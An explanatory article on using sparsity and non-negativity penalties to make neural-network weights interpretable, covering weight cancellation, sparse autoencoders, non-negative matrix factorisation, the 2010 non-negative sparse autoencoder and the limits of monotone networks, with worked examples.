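# Sparsity and non-negativity penalties for interpretable neural network weights

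## Why the sign and number of weights matter to a reader

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to further units. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does its task. Sparsity and non-negativity penalties are extra terms in that loss. A sparsity penalty raises the loss for nonzero weights, so training leaves many weights at or near zero, while a non-negativity penalty raises it for negative weights, so few remain below zero. Researchers add these penalties in the hope that a person can then work out from the weights what each unit does. Most networks trained with penalties on negative weights are small by current standards, and their data are handwritten digits, photographs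 of toys or newswire stories.

### How weights cancel

Ng (2011), in *Sparse autoencoder*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, starts from a unit with three inputs. Its output is

$$f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + b), \qquad f(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $b$ is the bias, a constant that shifts the sum, and $f$ is the sigmoid, which squeezes any sum into the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose the weights are 8, −8 and 1 and the bias is 0. Inputs of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 contribute 7.2, −7.2 and 0.5, so the sum is 0.5 and the output is about 0.62. Inputs of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 give the same output. The two large weights make the unit respond to the difference between the first two inputs, but someone who saw only the weight of 8 would conclude that it detects the first input. If these inputs are neighbouring pixels that nearly always have the same value, their contributions cancel on most images and the output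 depends mainly on the small third weight. This is easy to spot with three weights but harder with the 784 weights of a unit that reads a 28 × 28 image.

Training produces such pairs because subtraction is useful. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give the example of two sensors on a head. One records a brain signal plus a distractor such as the heartbeat, $x_1 = s + d$, and the other records only the distractor, $x_2 = d$. Weights of 1 and −1 recover the signal perfectly, but a reader could wrongly conclude from them that both sensors carry the signal equally. A surgeon who read the weights as a map of the brain could cut in the wrong place. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) repeats the example and extends the warning to common methods for explaining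 machine-learning models. In *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026), even linear models that predicted well had weights of opposite sign on adjacent, physically similar features.

If all weights and inputs are non-negative, each input can only add to the sum. Raising an input then never lowers the unit's output, and a large weight means the same thing whatever the other inputs are. This makes the weights easier to interpret, but it doesn't guarantee that an input with a large weight carries the signal. Haufe and colleagues constructed a case where the best classifier gives a weight of 2 to a channel with no information about the class, and a weight of 1 to the informative channel. The noise in the two channels moves in opposite directions, so the weighted sum cancels it. The same can happen with non-negative inputs. If $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = 1 - d$, where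 $s$ is the signal and $d$ is noise, weights of 1 and 1 with a bias of −1 return $s$, even though $x_2$ contains none of it.

Fewer nonzero weights leave a reader less to explain. A zero weight needs no explanation because, as *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out, it contributes nothing to the model's behaviour. If 700 of a unit's 784 weights are zero, the reader has only 84 left to examine, though those 84 may still be hard to interpret.

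### Autoencoders and softmax layers

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through a hidden layer. In the notation of Hosseini-Asl, Zurada and Nasraoui (2015), in *Deep Learning of Part-based Representation of Data Using Sparse Autoencoders*, an input $\mathbf{x}$ with entries between 0 and 1 goes through an encoder and then a decoder:

$$\mathbf{h} = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_1), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_2\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_2).$$

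Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, applied to each entry, $\mathbf{h}$ holds the activities of the hidden units and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. Training lowers the reconstruction error, averaged over $m$ examples:

$$J_E = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}\frac{1}{2}\left\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(r)} - \mathbf{x}^{(r)}\right\|^2.$$

(Some papers drop the ½, which doubles this term relative to any penalty added to it.) Copying an input is useful only for what the hidden layer must learn when a constraint prevents plain copying. In Ng's example, 50 hidden units must encode a 100-pixel image, which works only if the pixels are correlated and the network learns those correlations.

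Each row of $\mathbf{W}_1$ holds the weights from the input to one hidden unit. When the input is an image, one can also draw the row as an image, called the unit's receptive field. Ng justifies looking at it on the grounds that, among all inputs whose squared entries sum to at most 1, the one that activates the unit most is the row itself, scaled to meet that limit. But a negative weight requires a negative pixel in that input, and ordinary images have none. The receptive field of a unit with weights of both signs therefore shows an input the unit will never receive.

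A classifier needs one more layer. The softmax output layer computes a score for each class, the logit, as a weighted sum of hidden activities plus a bias, and turns the $c$ logits into probabilities:

$$\text{softmax}(\mathbf{v})_i = \frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{c} e^{v_j}}, \qquad \mathbf{v} = \mathbf{W}_C\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_C.$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The training loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to all three changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. A hidden unit with weights of 2, −1 and 0 to three classes therefore has the same effect on the probabilities as one with weights of 3, 0 and 1. A negative weight in this layer counts against a class only relative to the others, so a reader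 can learn little from its sign alone.

In the 2010s, researchers built deep networks by training one autoencoder on the data and a second on the hidden activities of the first, then putting a softmax layer on top. Finally, they trained the whole stack on labelled examples, a stage called fine-tuning.

### Two kinds of sparsity

Weight sparsity is the share of a trained network's weights that are zero or close to it, and it is the same for every input. Activation sparsity is the share of hidden units whose output is zero or close to it for a given input. Either can occur without the other. A unit with 784 sizeable weights and a very negative bias is inactive on almost every image, while a unit with a single non-zero weight and a large positive bias is always active. The two can also increase together. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), forcing more of a language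 model's weights to zero also made its internal activations sparser.

Sparse autoencoders of the older kind aim at activation sparsity. Let $q_j$ be the average activity of hidden unit $j$ over the training set and $p$ a small target, typically 0.05. The loss then gains the term

$$J_{KL} = \sum_j \left( (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q_j} + p\ln\frac{p}{q_j} \right).$$

Each term in the sum is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when $q_j = p$ and grows without limit as $q_j$ approaches 0 or 1. For a target of $p = 0.05$, a unit with average activity 0.2 adds about 0.09 to the sum, and a unit with average activity 0.5 adds about 0.49.

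The sparsity term constrains only a unit's average activity over examples. A unit that is fully on for one image in twenty and off for the rest meets a target of 0.05, but so does a unit that sits at 0.05 for every image and gives the decoder no information, although the reconstruction error discourages the second kind. The term also does not directly penalize the weights, so training can satisfy it by adjusting the biases. When weights and inputs are both non-negative, training has to use the biases, because the sum inside the sigmoid cannot fall below the bias. An average activity of 0.05 then requires a bias of about −2.9 or lower. The bias supplies the inhibition that negative weights would have provided, but a picture of the receptive field does not show it.

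### Penalties on the weights themselves

A symmetric penalty charges for a weight's size whatever its sign. The two standard forms, with the gradients that they add for a single weight, are

$$\text{L2: } \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum w^2, \text{ gradient } \lambda w; \qquad \text{L1: } \lambda\sum |w|, \text{ gradient } \lambda\,\text{sign}(w).$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each training step moves a weight against the gradient, so the L2 penalty multiplies the weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step, which is why it is called weight decay. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the L2 penalty pushes a weight of 2 towards zero with force 0.2 and a weight of 0.01 with force 0.001. The L1 penalty pushes both with force 0.1.

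The choice of penalty determines whether weights reach exactly zero. Without a penalty, a weight $w$ with loss $\frac{1}{2}(w-a)^2$ settles at $a$. With the L2 penalty it settles at $a/(1+\lambda)$, which is closer to zero than $a$ but is zero only if $a$ is. With the L1 penalty it settles $\lambda$ closer to zero than $a$, or at exactly zero if $|a| \le \lambda$. For $a = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the L2 penalty gives about 0.045 and the L1 penalty gives exactly 0. Fleuret, in *L2 and L1 penalties*, attributes the L2 result to the derivative of the square, which vanishes at zero.

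The L1 penalty has no derivative at zero. *Regularization*, a chapter of McGill University course notes, describes two ways to handle this: using special optimisation algorithms or using $\text{sign}(w)$ in place of the derivative. With the second method, fixed-size steps tend to move a small weight back and forth across zero, so it ends up near zero but not exactly zero. This is one reason to count weights "close to zero" when measuring weight sparsity.

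Ordinary weight decay already limits the worst cancellation. *Weight Decay*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes two thermometers side by side. Because their readings almost agree, weights of 1 and 1 make nearly the same predictions as weights of 501 and −499. The sums of squares are 2 and 500,002, so even a tiny $\lambda$ rules out the second pair. But the penalty is the same for (1, −1) as for (1, 1), and it barely changes the sensor example of Haufe and colleagues.

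A one-sided penalty applies the L1 or L2 term only to negative weights, pushing them up towards zero. Only the rest of the loss acts on the other weights.

### Parts without subtraction

The hope that non-negative weights will be readable ones comes from non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which Lee and Seung applied to images of faces in 1999. Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* (2004), sets out the method. The data form a matrix $\mathbf{V}$ with one image per column, and the algorithm looks for two smaller matrices with

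$$\mathbf{V} \approx \mathbf{W}\mathbf{H}, \qquad \text{all entries of } \mathbf{W} \text{ and } \mathbf{H} \geq 0,$$

that make the squared error $\|\mathbf{V} - \mathbf{W}\mathbf{H}\|^2$ as small as possible. The columns of $\mathbf{W}$ are basis images, the building blocks. Each column of $\mathbf{H}$ lists how much of every block goes into one picture.

Older methods such as principal component analysis allow both positive and negative values, so they can build a 3 by taking an 8 and subtracting the strokes on its left. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) can only add, so it can't use an 8-shaped block to build a 3, but it can use a single curved stroke in both digits. On images of faces, Lee and Seung obtained blocks that looked like mouths, noses and eyes. A description that adds pieces together without subtracting any is called a part-based representation.

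An autoencoder resembles NMF, with its decoder weights acting as $\mathbf{W}$ and its hidden activities as $\mathbf{H}$. Sigmoid activities are never negative, so only the weights need constraining. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues also see a practical advantage in autoencoders, because a trained one encodes new data in one quick pass, while NMF has to run a computationally heavy optimisation. But NMF imposes a hard constraint that allows no negative entries, whereas a penalty is a soft constraint. Negative weights increase the penalty but can survive where they lower the rest of the loss by enough. Ayinde and Zurada, in *Constrained Autoencoders for Data Representation and Dictionary Learning*, concede that in practice cancellation is "discouraged rather than eliminated", for the sake of accuracy.

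Non-negativity alone does not guarantee that NMF will learn parts. In Hoyer's experiments on face images, whether the basis images were local also depended on how sparse they were. NMF produced facial features on the CBCL face database, as it had for Lee and Seung, but it produced blurred whole faces on the ORL database, where the faces are less well aligned. Hoyer therefore added a constraint that fixes how sparse the basis images must be. As he raised the required sparseness on ORL from 0.5 to 0.75, local parts replaced the whole faces. When he lowered it to 0.2 on CBCL, the basis images were no longer local.

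Donoho and Stodden (2003) proved in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* that NMF finds the true parts of a set of images under certain conditions. Roughly, each part must have pixels of its own, and the images must show the parts in all combinations. Handwritten digits probably don't meet these conditions, because their strokes overlap and combine in only a few ways.

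Hoyer's measure of sparseness has outlived his algorithm, and later work on autoencoders uses it to score receptive fields. For a list of $n$ numbers it is

$$\frac{\sqrt{n} - L_1/L_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1},$$

where $L_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $L_2$ the square root of the sum of squares. With four weights, $\sqrt{n}$ is 2 and the arithmetic is short:

| Weights | L1 norm | L2 norm | Hoyer's measure |
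|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.414 | 0.586 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.3 | 1.015 | 0.719 |

Doubling every weight leaves the result unchanged, so the measure can compare networks whose weights differ in scale. *DeepHoyer* (2019) cites a survey in which the measure met five of six desirable criteria, more than any other in common use. The last row shows its weakness, since a list with no zeros scores higher than one that is half zeros. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) says the measure arguably captures skewness rather than sparsity, but still uses it. The measure is also undefined for a unit whose weights are all zero. Because it takes absolute values, (1, −1, 0, 0) scores the same 0.586 as (1, 1, 0, 0), so a reader cannot tell from a high score whether any of the weights cancel.

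## Weight decay that depends on sign: the 2010 non-negative sparse autoencoder

NMF works on a whole data set at once, so it is poorly suited to a robot that must learn while it operates. In 2010, Lemme, Reinhart and Steil's *Efficient online learning of a non-negative sparse autoencoder* proposed a network, the NNSAE, that learns from one image at a time and still ends up with non-negative weights. Later researchers used the NNSAE as a baseline for their own autoencoders.

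The NNSAE is simpler than the autoencoder described above. It has one weight matrix, which serves both for encoding and, transposed, for decoding:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}^T f(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}), \qquad f_j(g_j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_j g_j + b_j)}}.$$

Here $g_j$ is the weighted sum that enters hidden unit $j$, and each unit has its own slope $a_j$ and bias $b_j$. The output has no sigmoid and no bias, so the reconstruction of pixel $i$ is $\sum_j w_{ij}h_j$, where $w_{ij}$ is the weight between pixel $i$ and unit $j$. A single image of a unit's receptive field therefore shows both what the unit responds to and what it adds to the reconstruction. If no weight is negative, the reconstruction is purely a sum of these images, as in NMF.

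### The update

After each image, training changes every weight in two steps. The first corrects the error:

$$\tilde{w}_{ij} = w_{ij} + \eta\,(x_i - \hat{x}_i)\,h_j.$$

The rule raises the weights between a pixel and the active hidden units when the reconstructed pixel is too dark, and lowers them when it is too bright. This is only part of the true gradient, because the rule ignores how the same weight affects the hidden unit's activity. As a result, each weight's update can be computed from just the error at its pixel and the activity of its hidden unit.

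The learning rate $\eta$ is $0.01/(\|\mathbf{h}\|^2 + 0.002)$, so it shrinks when many units are active. With the activities held constant, each weight update moves the reconstruction by $\eta\|\mathbf{h}\|^2$ times the error, which is almost exactly 1% of the error. Each image therefore gets about the same proportional correction however many units respond to it.

The second step is the decay, which depends on the sign of the corrected weight:

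$$w_{ij}^{\text{new}} = \tilde{w}_{ij} + d(\tilde{w}_{ij}), \qquad d(\tilde{w}) = \begin{cases} -\alpha\,\tilde{w} & \text{if } \tilde{w} < 0 \\ -\beta\,\tilde{w} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A negative weight $\tilde{w}$ becomes $(1-\alpha)\tilde{w}$, and any other weight becomes $(1-\beta)\tilde{w}$. Setting $\alpha = \beta$ gives ordinary weight decay. Setting $\beta = 0$, as Lemme and colleagues did when they tested $\alpha$, gives the gradient step of an L2 penalty on negative weights only.

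Suppose the error correction takes a weight to −0.04. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the decay removes a tenth of that and leaves −0.036. With $\alpha = 1$ it removes everything and leaves exactly 0. The same happens to every negative weight at every step, so for $\beta = 0$ the whole update becomes

$$w_{ij}^{\text{new}} = \max(0, \tilde{w}_{ij}),$$

which is a hard constraint. This may seem to contradict the rule that an L2 penalty does not produce exact zeros. But that rule describes where a weight settles when the penalty competes with the rest of the loss. Here the decay comes after the error correction and acts on its result, and with $\alpha = 1$ a single step covers the full distance to zero.

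Later autoencoders use the same operation without calling it decay. *Fixed points of nonnegative neural networks* (2021) trains an autoencoder with 200 hidden units on handwritten digits and clips negative weights to zero after each step. In *Part-based approximations for morphological operators using asymmetric auto-encoders* (2019), Ponchon, Velasco-Forero and colleagues clip only the decoder's weights. They prefer clipping because, in their view, asymmetric decay does not ensure that all weights are non-negative. That is true of the NNSAE for $\alpha$ below 1, but not for $\alpha = 1$, the setting its inventors adopted.

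### Keeping the codes sparse

Non-negative weights can't keep units quiet, so the NNSAE leaves this to intrinsic plasticity, which Butko and Triesch, in *Exploring the Role of Intrinsic Plasticity for the Learning of Sensory Representations*, describe as a neuron's ability to regulate its firing by adapting its own excitability. In the model, each unit adjusts its slope and bias after every input so that its activity follows a roughly exponential distribution, low for most images and high for a few. For a target mean $\mu$ the changes are

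$$\Delta b = \eta_{IP}\left(1 - \left(2+\tfrac{1}{\mu}\right)h + \tfrac{1}{\mu}h^2\right), \qquad \Delta a = \frac{\eta_{IP}}{a} + g\,\Delta b.$$

Lemme and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0.2 and $\eta_{IP}$ to 0.0001. The bias of an inactive unit ($h = 0$) then rises by 0.0001, and that of a fully active unit ($h = 1$) falls by the same amount. The biases start at −3 and are reduced by a further 0.00001 at every step, which makes the codes even sparser.

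Unlike the Kullback-Leibler term, intrinsic plasticity also discourages a unit from having the same activity for every image. The bias of such a unit soon stabilizes, with its activity at around 0.15, but its slope keeps growing. The steeper slope magnifies small differences between images, so the unit starts to respond to some images more than others.

### How much penalty is enough

Lemme and colleagues tested the decay on MNIST-basic, a version of the MNIST handwritten digits with 50,000 test images and 12,000 training images, which they split into 10,000 for training and 2,000 for validation. The network had 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, with all weights initially between 0.95 and 1.05. They trained it for 100 passes through the training images. The results below are averages over ten runs with $\beta = 0$. The error is the mean squared error per pixel, and both sparseness columns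 use Hoyer's measure.

| α | Test error | Sparseness of weights | Sparseness of codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0107 | 0.533 | 0.395 |
| 0.1 | 0.0149 | 0.938 | 0.347 |
| 0.2 | 0.0149 | 0.936 | 0.347 |
| 0.3 | 0.0150 | 0.940 | 0.346 |
| 1 | 0.0151 | 0.932 | 0.351 |

Nearly all of the change happens between the first two rows, where the error rises by 39%. This is far more than the variation between runs, whose standard deviation is below 0.0001. So negative weights helped the network reconstruct digits more accurately.

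The increase in weight sparseness from 0.533 to 0.93 is larger than it looks. A receptive field with $k$ equal weights and 784 − $k$ zeros scores $(28 - \sqrt{k})/27$, so 0.533 corresponds to about 185 equal weights and 0.93 to about 8. The receptive fields, which Lemme and colleagues call filters, shrank from areas that could cover most of a digit to small blobs.

The weights become sparse, even though the penalty applies only to negative ones, because no unit can cancel what another adds to the reconstructed image. If a unit adds ink where an image has none, the error correction lowers the weight responsible. This continues on every such image until the weight reaches zero, and the decay then stops it from falling further. Without the decay, the weight could become negative and cancel ink from other units, and large overlapping filters would remain useful.

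The codes also became less sparse, probably because drawing a digit takes more small blobs than large strokes. Someone interpreting the network gets simpler units but has to consider more of them for each image.

In the NNSAE, $\alpha = 0.1$ is a strong constraint, even though it is small compared with 1. Lemme and colleagues called it "rather moderate" and concluded that it was enough to change the solution completely. In ordinary gradient descent, the learning rate multiplies the penalty's gradient as well as the error's. In the NNSAE it multiplies only the error correction, so the decay acts at full strength after every image. A negative weight that receives no other updates loses 99% of its size within 44 images, and a single pass through the training set has 10,000.

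Repeated error corrections don't push the weight far below zero either. If each correction lowers it by $\delta$, the decay balances the corrections at $-\delta(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, or $-9\delta$ for $\alpha = 0.1$. If the 100 units have an average activity of 0.2, then $\|\mathbf{h}\|^2$ averages at least 4, which makes a typical $\eta$ about 0.0025 or less. For a pixel error of at most 1, $\delta$ is then at most 0.0025, and the weight stays above about −0.023. In the usual notation, where the learning rate also multiplies the penalty, $\alpha = 0.1$ corresponds to a penalty strength $\lambda = \alpha/\eta$ of at least 40. The penalty then pushes a weight of −0.1 upwards with a force of at least 4, while the error correction can push it down with a force of at most 1.

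The transition must therefore lie between 0 and 0.1, but the experiment tested no values in that range. With $\alpha = 0.001$, for example, the balance point would be $-999\delta$, which would allow sizeable negative weights. A penalty in this range might have given much of the sparseness with an increase in error smaller than 39%.

### The comparison with matrix factorisation

Lemme and colleagues then set $\alpha$ to 1 and compared the NNSAE with NMF and with NMFSC, Hoyer's version of NMF with fixed sparseness. They set NMFSC's sparseness to 0.9 for the weights and 0.35 for the codes to match the NNSAE.

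| Method | Training error | Validation error | Test error | Sparseness of codes | Sparseness of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 0.011 | 0.222 | 0.047 | 0.26 | 0.89 |
| NMFSC | 0.014 | 0.108 | 0.109 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| NNSAE | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.35 | 0.93 |

All three methods produce about equally sparse weights, which Lemme and colleagues attribute to non-negativity itself. This fits the explanation above, since NMF uses neither weight decay nor intrinsic plasticity but still prevents subtraction.

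On the test images, the NNSAE's error was about a third of NMF's and a seventh of NMFSC's. Lemme and colleagues read this as evidence that the autoencoder generalises better. But on the training images, NMF did slightly better than the NNSAE, and NMFSC only slightly worse. A set of 100 basis images learned from 10,000 digits should not fit those digits well and then fail this badly on more digits of the same kind.

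The validation errors suggest another explanation. To encode new images, Lemme and colleagues kept the NMF basis images fixed and updated only the codes, step by step, as in training. With a fixed basis, the best code for one image doesn't depend on the others, so 2,000 validation images and 50,000 test images from the same collection should have nearly the same error. The NNSAE's errors are close, at 0.016 and 0.015, but NMF's differ by a factor of almost five.

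NMF's validation error of 0.222 is also well above the lowest error that its basis images allow. Setting the code to zero always gives an entirely black reconstruction, which has an error of about 0.11 because MNIST pixels have a mean of about 0.13 and a standard deviation of about 0.31. NMF's error is twice that, so the procedure had not found codes anywhere near the best ones.

Gillis and Glineur (2011), in *Accelerated Multiplicative Updates and Hierarchical ALS Algorithms for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, point out that with one factor fixed, NMF reduces to non-negative least squares, a convex problem that standard methods solve efficiently. They also note that Lee and Seung's multiplicative updates, the best-known way to compute NMF, converge rather slowly, especially on data with few zeros. Lemme and colleagues ran NMF for 100 iterations on the training set to match the NNSAE's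 100 passes. These equal counts don't imply equal progress, because one NMF iteration updates each factor once, while one NNSAE pass makes 10,000 updates.

Egendal, Brøndum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relation Between Autoencoders and Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, ran a cleaner test comparing NMF with an autoencoder on mutation counts from cancer genomes. They fixed each method's learned basis and computed the test codes by non-negative least squares. NMF had the lower average error on both training and test data for all three cancers, and the autoencoder's test error was on average between 1.2 and 2.5 times as high. However, they used a fully linear autoencoder whose basis could only contain combinations of training examples, not the NNSAE.

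Tests on digits also fail to confirm NMF's poor result. Ponchon and colleagues reran the NNSAE on the full MNIST collection and got a test error of 0.015, the same as in 2010, while sparse NMF got 0.011. They had fitted the NMF directly to the test images, which gave it an unfair advantage, but NMF also reconstructed test digits more accurately than the NNSAE in an earlier comparison by Hosseini-Asl and colleagues. The 2010 figures are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder learns better parts than NMF, though the claim that the NNSAE encodes new images quickly is easier to defend.

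The NNSAE's parts are also not always the ones a person would choose. Ponchon and colleagues judged sparse NMF's basis images clean and highly interpretable, but found the NNSAE's shapes "too local". A unit that responds to ink in one small patch is easy to describe, but the description does little to explain how a 3 differs from an 8.

Lemme and colleagues extended the work in *Online learning and generalization of parts-based image representations by Non-Negative Sparse Autoencoders* (2012). *Paper Summary*, a review of the article, describes an experiment on artificial images built from 18 known parts. When the network had more than 18 hidden units, it used only 18. On MNIST and on face images, the number of units in use also levelled off as the network grew, whereas an ordinary autoencoder used all of its units. A reader interpreting the network can skip the unused units. In 2010 Lemme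 and colleagues had also asked whether non-negative codes would improve classification, and how the decay would affect the fine-tuning of several stacked networks.

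## A classifier with non-negative weights, and what such a network can compute

The NNSAE learns from images without labels, whereas Chorowski and Zurada (2015), in *Learning Understandable Neural Networks With Nonnegative Weight Constraints*, train a classifier with non-negative weights. They point out that decision trees and rule learners produce flat models, which go from the raw data to the answer without building intermediate concepts. Neural networks build such concepts in their hidden layers, but people can't easily read them. Zurada (2014), in the lecture abstract *Towards Better Understanding of Data*, attributes this partly to terms that cancel inside the network.

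Chorowski and Zurada trained their classifier on MNIST and on Reuters newswire stories. They compared the patterns it learned with those from an ordinary network, principal component analysis and NMF, and concluded that the constraint makes the network's operation easier to interpret. The comparison with NMF is useful because NMF's parts only have to rebuild the image, while a classifier's parts have to help tell one class from another.

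However, telling classes apart often seems to require subtraction. A 3 differs from an 8 in the strokes it lacks, and a network without negative weights has no obvious way to lower the score for 3 when those strokes are present.

### More input can never lower an output

Some activation functions never decrease as their input rises. Examples are the sigmoid and the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves other sums unchanged. If a network uses such functions and all its weights are non-negative, raising an input can't make any unit in the first hidden layer less active. The same then holds for each later layer, up to the output.

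*MonoNet* (2023), which builds interpretable networks on this property, puts the argument in terms of derivatives. If $z_i$ is the sum that enters unit $i$ of layer $k+1$, then

$$\frac{\partial h_i^{(k+1)}}{\partial h_j^{(k)}} = \sigma'(z_i)\,W_{ij}^{(k)} \geq 0.$$

The chain rule only multiplies and adds these non-negative terms, so no output has a negative derivative with respect to any input. Such a function is monotone.

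Suppose a network has one output that should be high for a 3 and low for every other digit. Adding ink on the left turns a 3 into an 8. The added ink can't lower the output, so the 8 scores at least as high as the original 3.

The smallest problem of this kind is XOR, where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Wang, Powell and colleagues (2022), in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?*, use it to prove a general limit. The correct answers for the inputs (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) are 0, 1 and 0, but a monotone output $F$ must satisfy

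$$F(0,0) \leq F(1,0) \leq F(1,1).$$

$F(1,0)$ should be 1 and $F(1,1)$ should be 0, but $F(1,1)$ is at least as large as $F(1,0)$, so at least one of them is wrong by 0.5 or more. A network that always returned 0.5 would have no larger worst-case error. Adding units or layers can't bring this error below 0.5, and neither can allowing biases of any sign, as Wang and colleagues do.

Ordinary networks are universal approximators, meaning that with enough units they can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as desired. XOR extends to such a function, $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$, so Wang and colleagues conclude that networks with only non-negative weights are not universal approximators. They also describe the two-class problems that these networks cannot solve with a single output. With two inputs, a single output cannot learn a boundary that slopes upwards, such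 as the line between $x_1 > x_2$ and $x_1 < x_2$. It also cannot pick out a class that lies inside a closed curve or consists of separate regions.

### How much a single unit loses

The loss of capability can be tiny or severe, depending on the data. *On the Classification Capability of Sign-Constrained Perceptrons* (Legenstein and Maass, 2008) studies a single unit that outputs 1 when its weighted sum reaches a threshold. One measure of its power is the VC-dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the unit can label in every possible way. With $n$ inputs and weights of any sign, the VC-dimension is $n+1$. Fixing the sign of every weight in advance lowers it only to $n$, so a unit with 784 pixel inputs goes from 785 to 784.

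Sets of points that a non-negative unit can label in every possible way are rare, however. When Legenstein and Maass drew sets of $n$ random points with coordinates between 0 and 1, the share with this property fell exponentially as $n$ grew. In the worst case, each image in a series contains all the ink of the one before, so the unit can switch from no to yes at most once along the series, and never back. It can therefore produce only 11 of the 1,024 possible labellings of ten such images, whereas an unconstrained unit could produce all of them if the images were linearly independent.

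If every image has the same total ink, requiring non-negative weights doesn't limit what a first-layer unit can compute. Adding a constant $c$ to all of a unit's weights raises its weighted sum by $c$ times the total ink. This increase is the same for every image, so lowering the bias by that amount cancels it. A large enough $c$ therefore removes any negative weights without changing the unit's output, which means the sign of a first-layer weight has no meaning by itself. Handwritten digits don't meet this condition, because an 8 usually has more ink than a 1, but documents represented by each word's share of the text do, because the shares always sum to one.

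As with the NNSAE, non-negativity alone can make the weights sparse. Legenstein and Maass cite a calculation by Brunel and colleagues showing that when a unit with non-negative weights stores nearly as many random patterns as it can, more than half of its weights are exactly zero.

### How the softmax brings subtraction back

Chorowski had proved a theorem that appears to contradict Wang and colleagues. A three-layer network with non-negative weights, counting the input as a layer, can shatter any set of points, meaning that for every labelling of the points, some choice of weights and biases gets every label right. Ayinde and Zurada (2018), in *Deep Learning of Nonnegativity-Constrained Autoencoders for Enhanced Understanding of Data*, restate the result with the condition that the biases take suitable negative values. XOR is a labelling of four points, so the theorem should cover it.

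Both results can hold because a classifier with a softmax layer compares its outputs, so only the differences between logits matter. If one adds the same number $\delta$ to hidden unit $j$'s weights to all $c$ classes, every logit rises by $\delta h_j$ and the common factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{v_i + \delta h_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{c} e^{v_k + \delta h_j}} = \frac{e^{\delta h_j}\,e^{v_i}}{e^{\delta h_j}\sum_{k=1}^{c} e^{v_k}} = \frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_{k=1}^{c} e^{v_k}}.$$

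A large enough $\delta$ makes all of the unit's weights non-negative. One can do this for each hidden unit, so requiring non-negative weights in the softmax layer does not rule out any classifier, although the choice of penalty affects which of the equivalent sets of weights training tends to produce. The shift can make the weights less sparse. For example, a unit with a weight of −1 to one of ten classes and 0 to the others ends up with a weight of 0 to that class and 1 to the other nine.

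XOR shows the shift at work. Let two hidden units compute $x_1 + x_2$ and switch from 0 to 1 when the sum exceeds 0.5 and 1.5, respectively. One solution gives class "1" the logit $2h_1 - 2h_2$ and class "0" the constant logit 1. Adding 2 to both classes' weights from $h_2$ removes the negative weight:

$$v_{1} = 2h_1, \qquad v_{0} = 1 + 2h_2.$$

| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Logit for "1" | Logit for "0" | Probability of "1" |
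|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.27 |

The network classifies all four inputs correctly with no negative weights. Its only negative parameters are the hidden biases, −0.5 and −1.5. Each logit is monotone, as the proof requires. When the input changes from (1,0) to (1,1), the logit for "1" stays at 2, but the logit for "0" rises above it. A digit classifier can separate a 3 from an 8 in the same way. The extra ink in an 8 never lowers the logit for 3, but it can raise the logit for 8 by more.

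Wang and colleagues' theorem covers activation functions that act on one unit at a time, which excludes the softmax because raising one logit lowers the probabilities of all the other classes. They say their limits on two-class problems extend easily to problems with more classes. This is true if each class has an output that must cross a fixed threshold by itself, but the XOR network is a counterexample when the prediction is the class with the highest score. They observe that a one-output network can solve XOR if a single output weight is negative. The softmax network has such a weight implicitly, because the difference between its logits is $2h_1 - 2h_2 - 1$.

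The shift also gives a short proof of Chorowski's theorem. Choose positive input weights that give every point in the set a different weighted sum, as almost any choice does, and sort the points by that sum. Then add one step unit for each gap between neighbouring points, using the same input weights for every unit and a threshold inside the gap. Moving from one point to the next switches on exactly one more unit. If output weights can have either sign, that unit can change the logits as the next label requires, and the shift then removes the negative weights. A set of $m$ points needs at most $m-1$ hidden units, and sigmoids with large weights can approximate the steps. For non-negative inputs, the thresholds become negative biases, which explains the condition that Ayinde and Zurada mention.

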